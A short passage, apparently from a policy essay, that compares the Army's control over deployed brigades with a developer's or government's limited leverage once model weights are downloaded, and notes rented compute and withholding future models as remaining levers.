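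Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, nobody can recall them as the Secretary can order a brigade home. A deployed brigade also depends on the Army for pay and spare parts, while a copy of the weights needs only chips and electricity to run, and its owner can make more copies. Rented compute is easier to withdraw, as Microsoft showed, but a user who has a copy of the weights can run it on another company's chips.

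A developer that has handed over a model can still withhold the next one. Like the Army's power to leave a bridging company out of its budget, withholding it has no effect on today's operation but could matter a great deal in two years, when the old model has fallen behind. It would matter much less if a competitor had a comparable model for sale, as OpenAI did on the evening of February 27.
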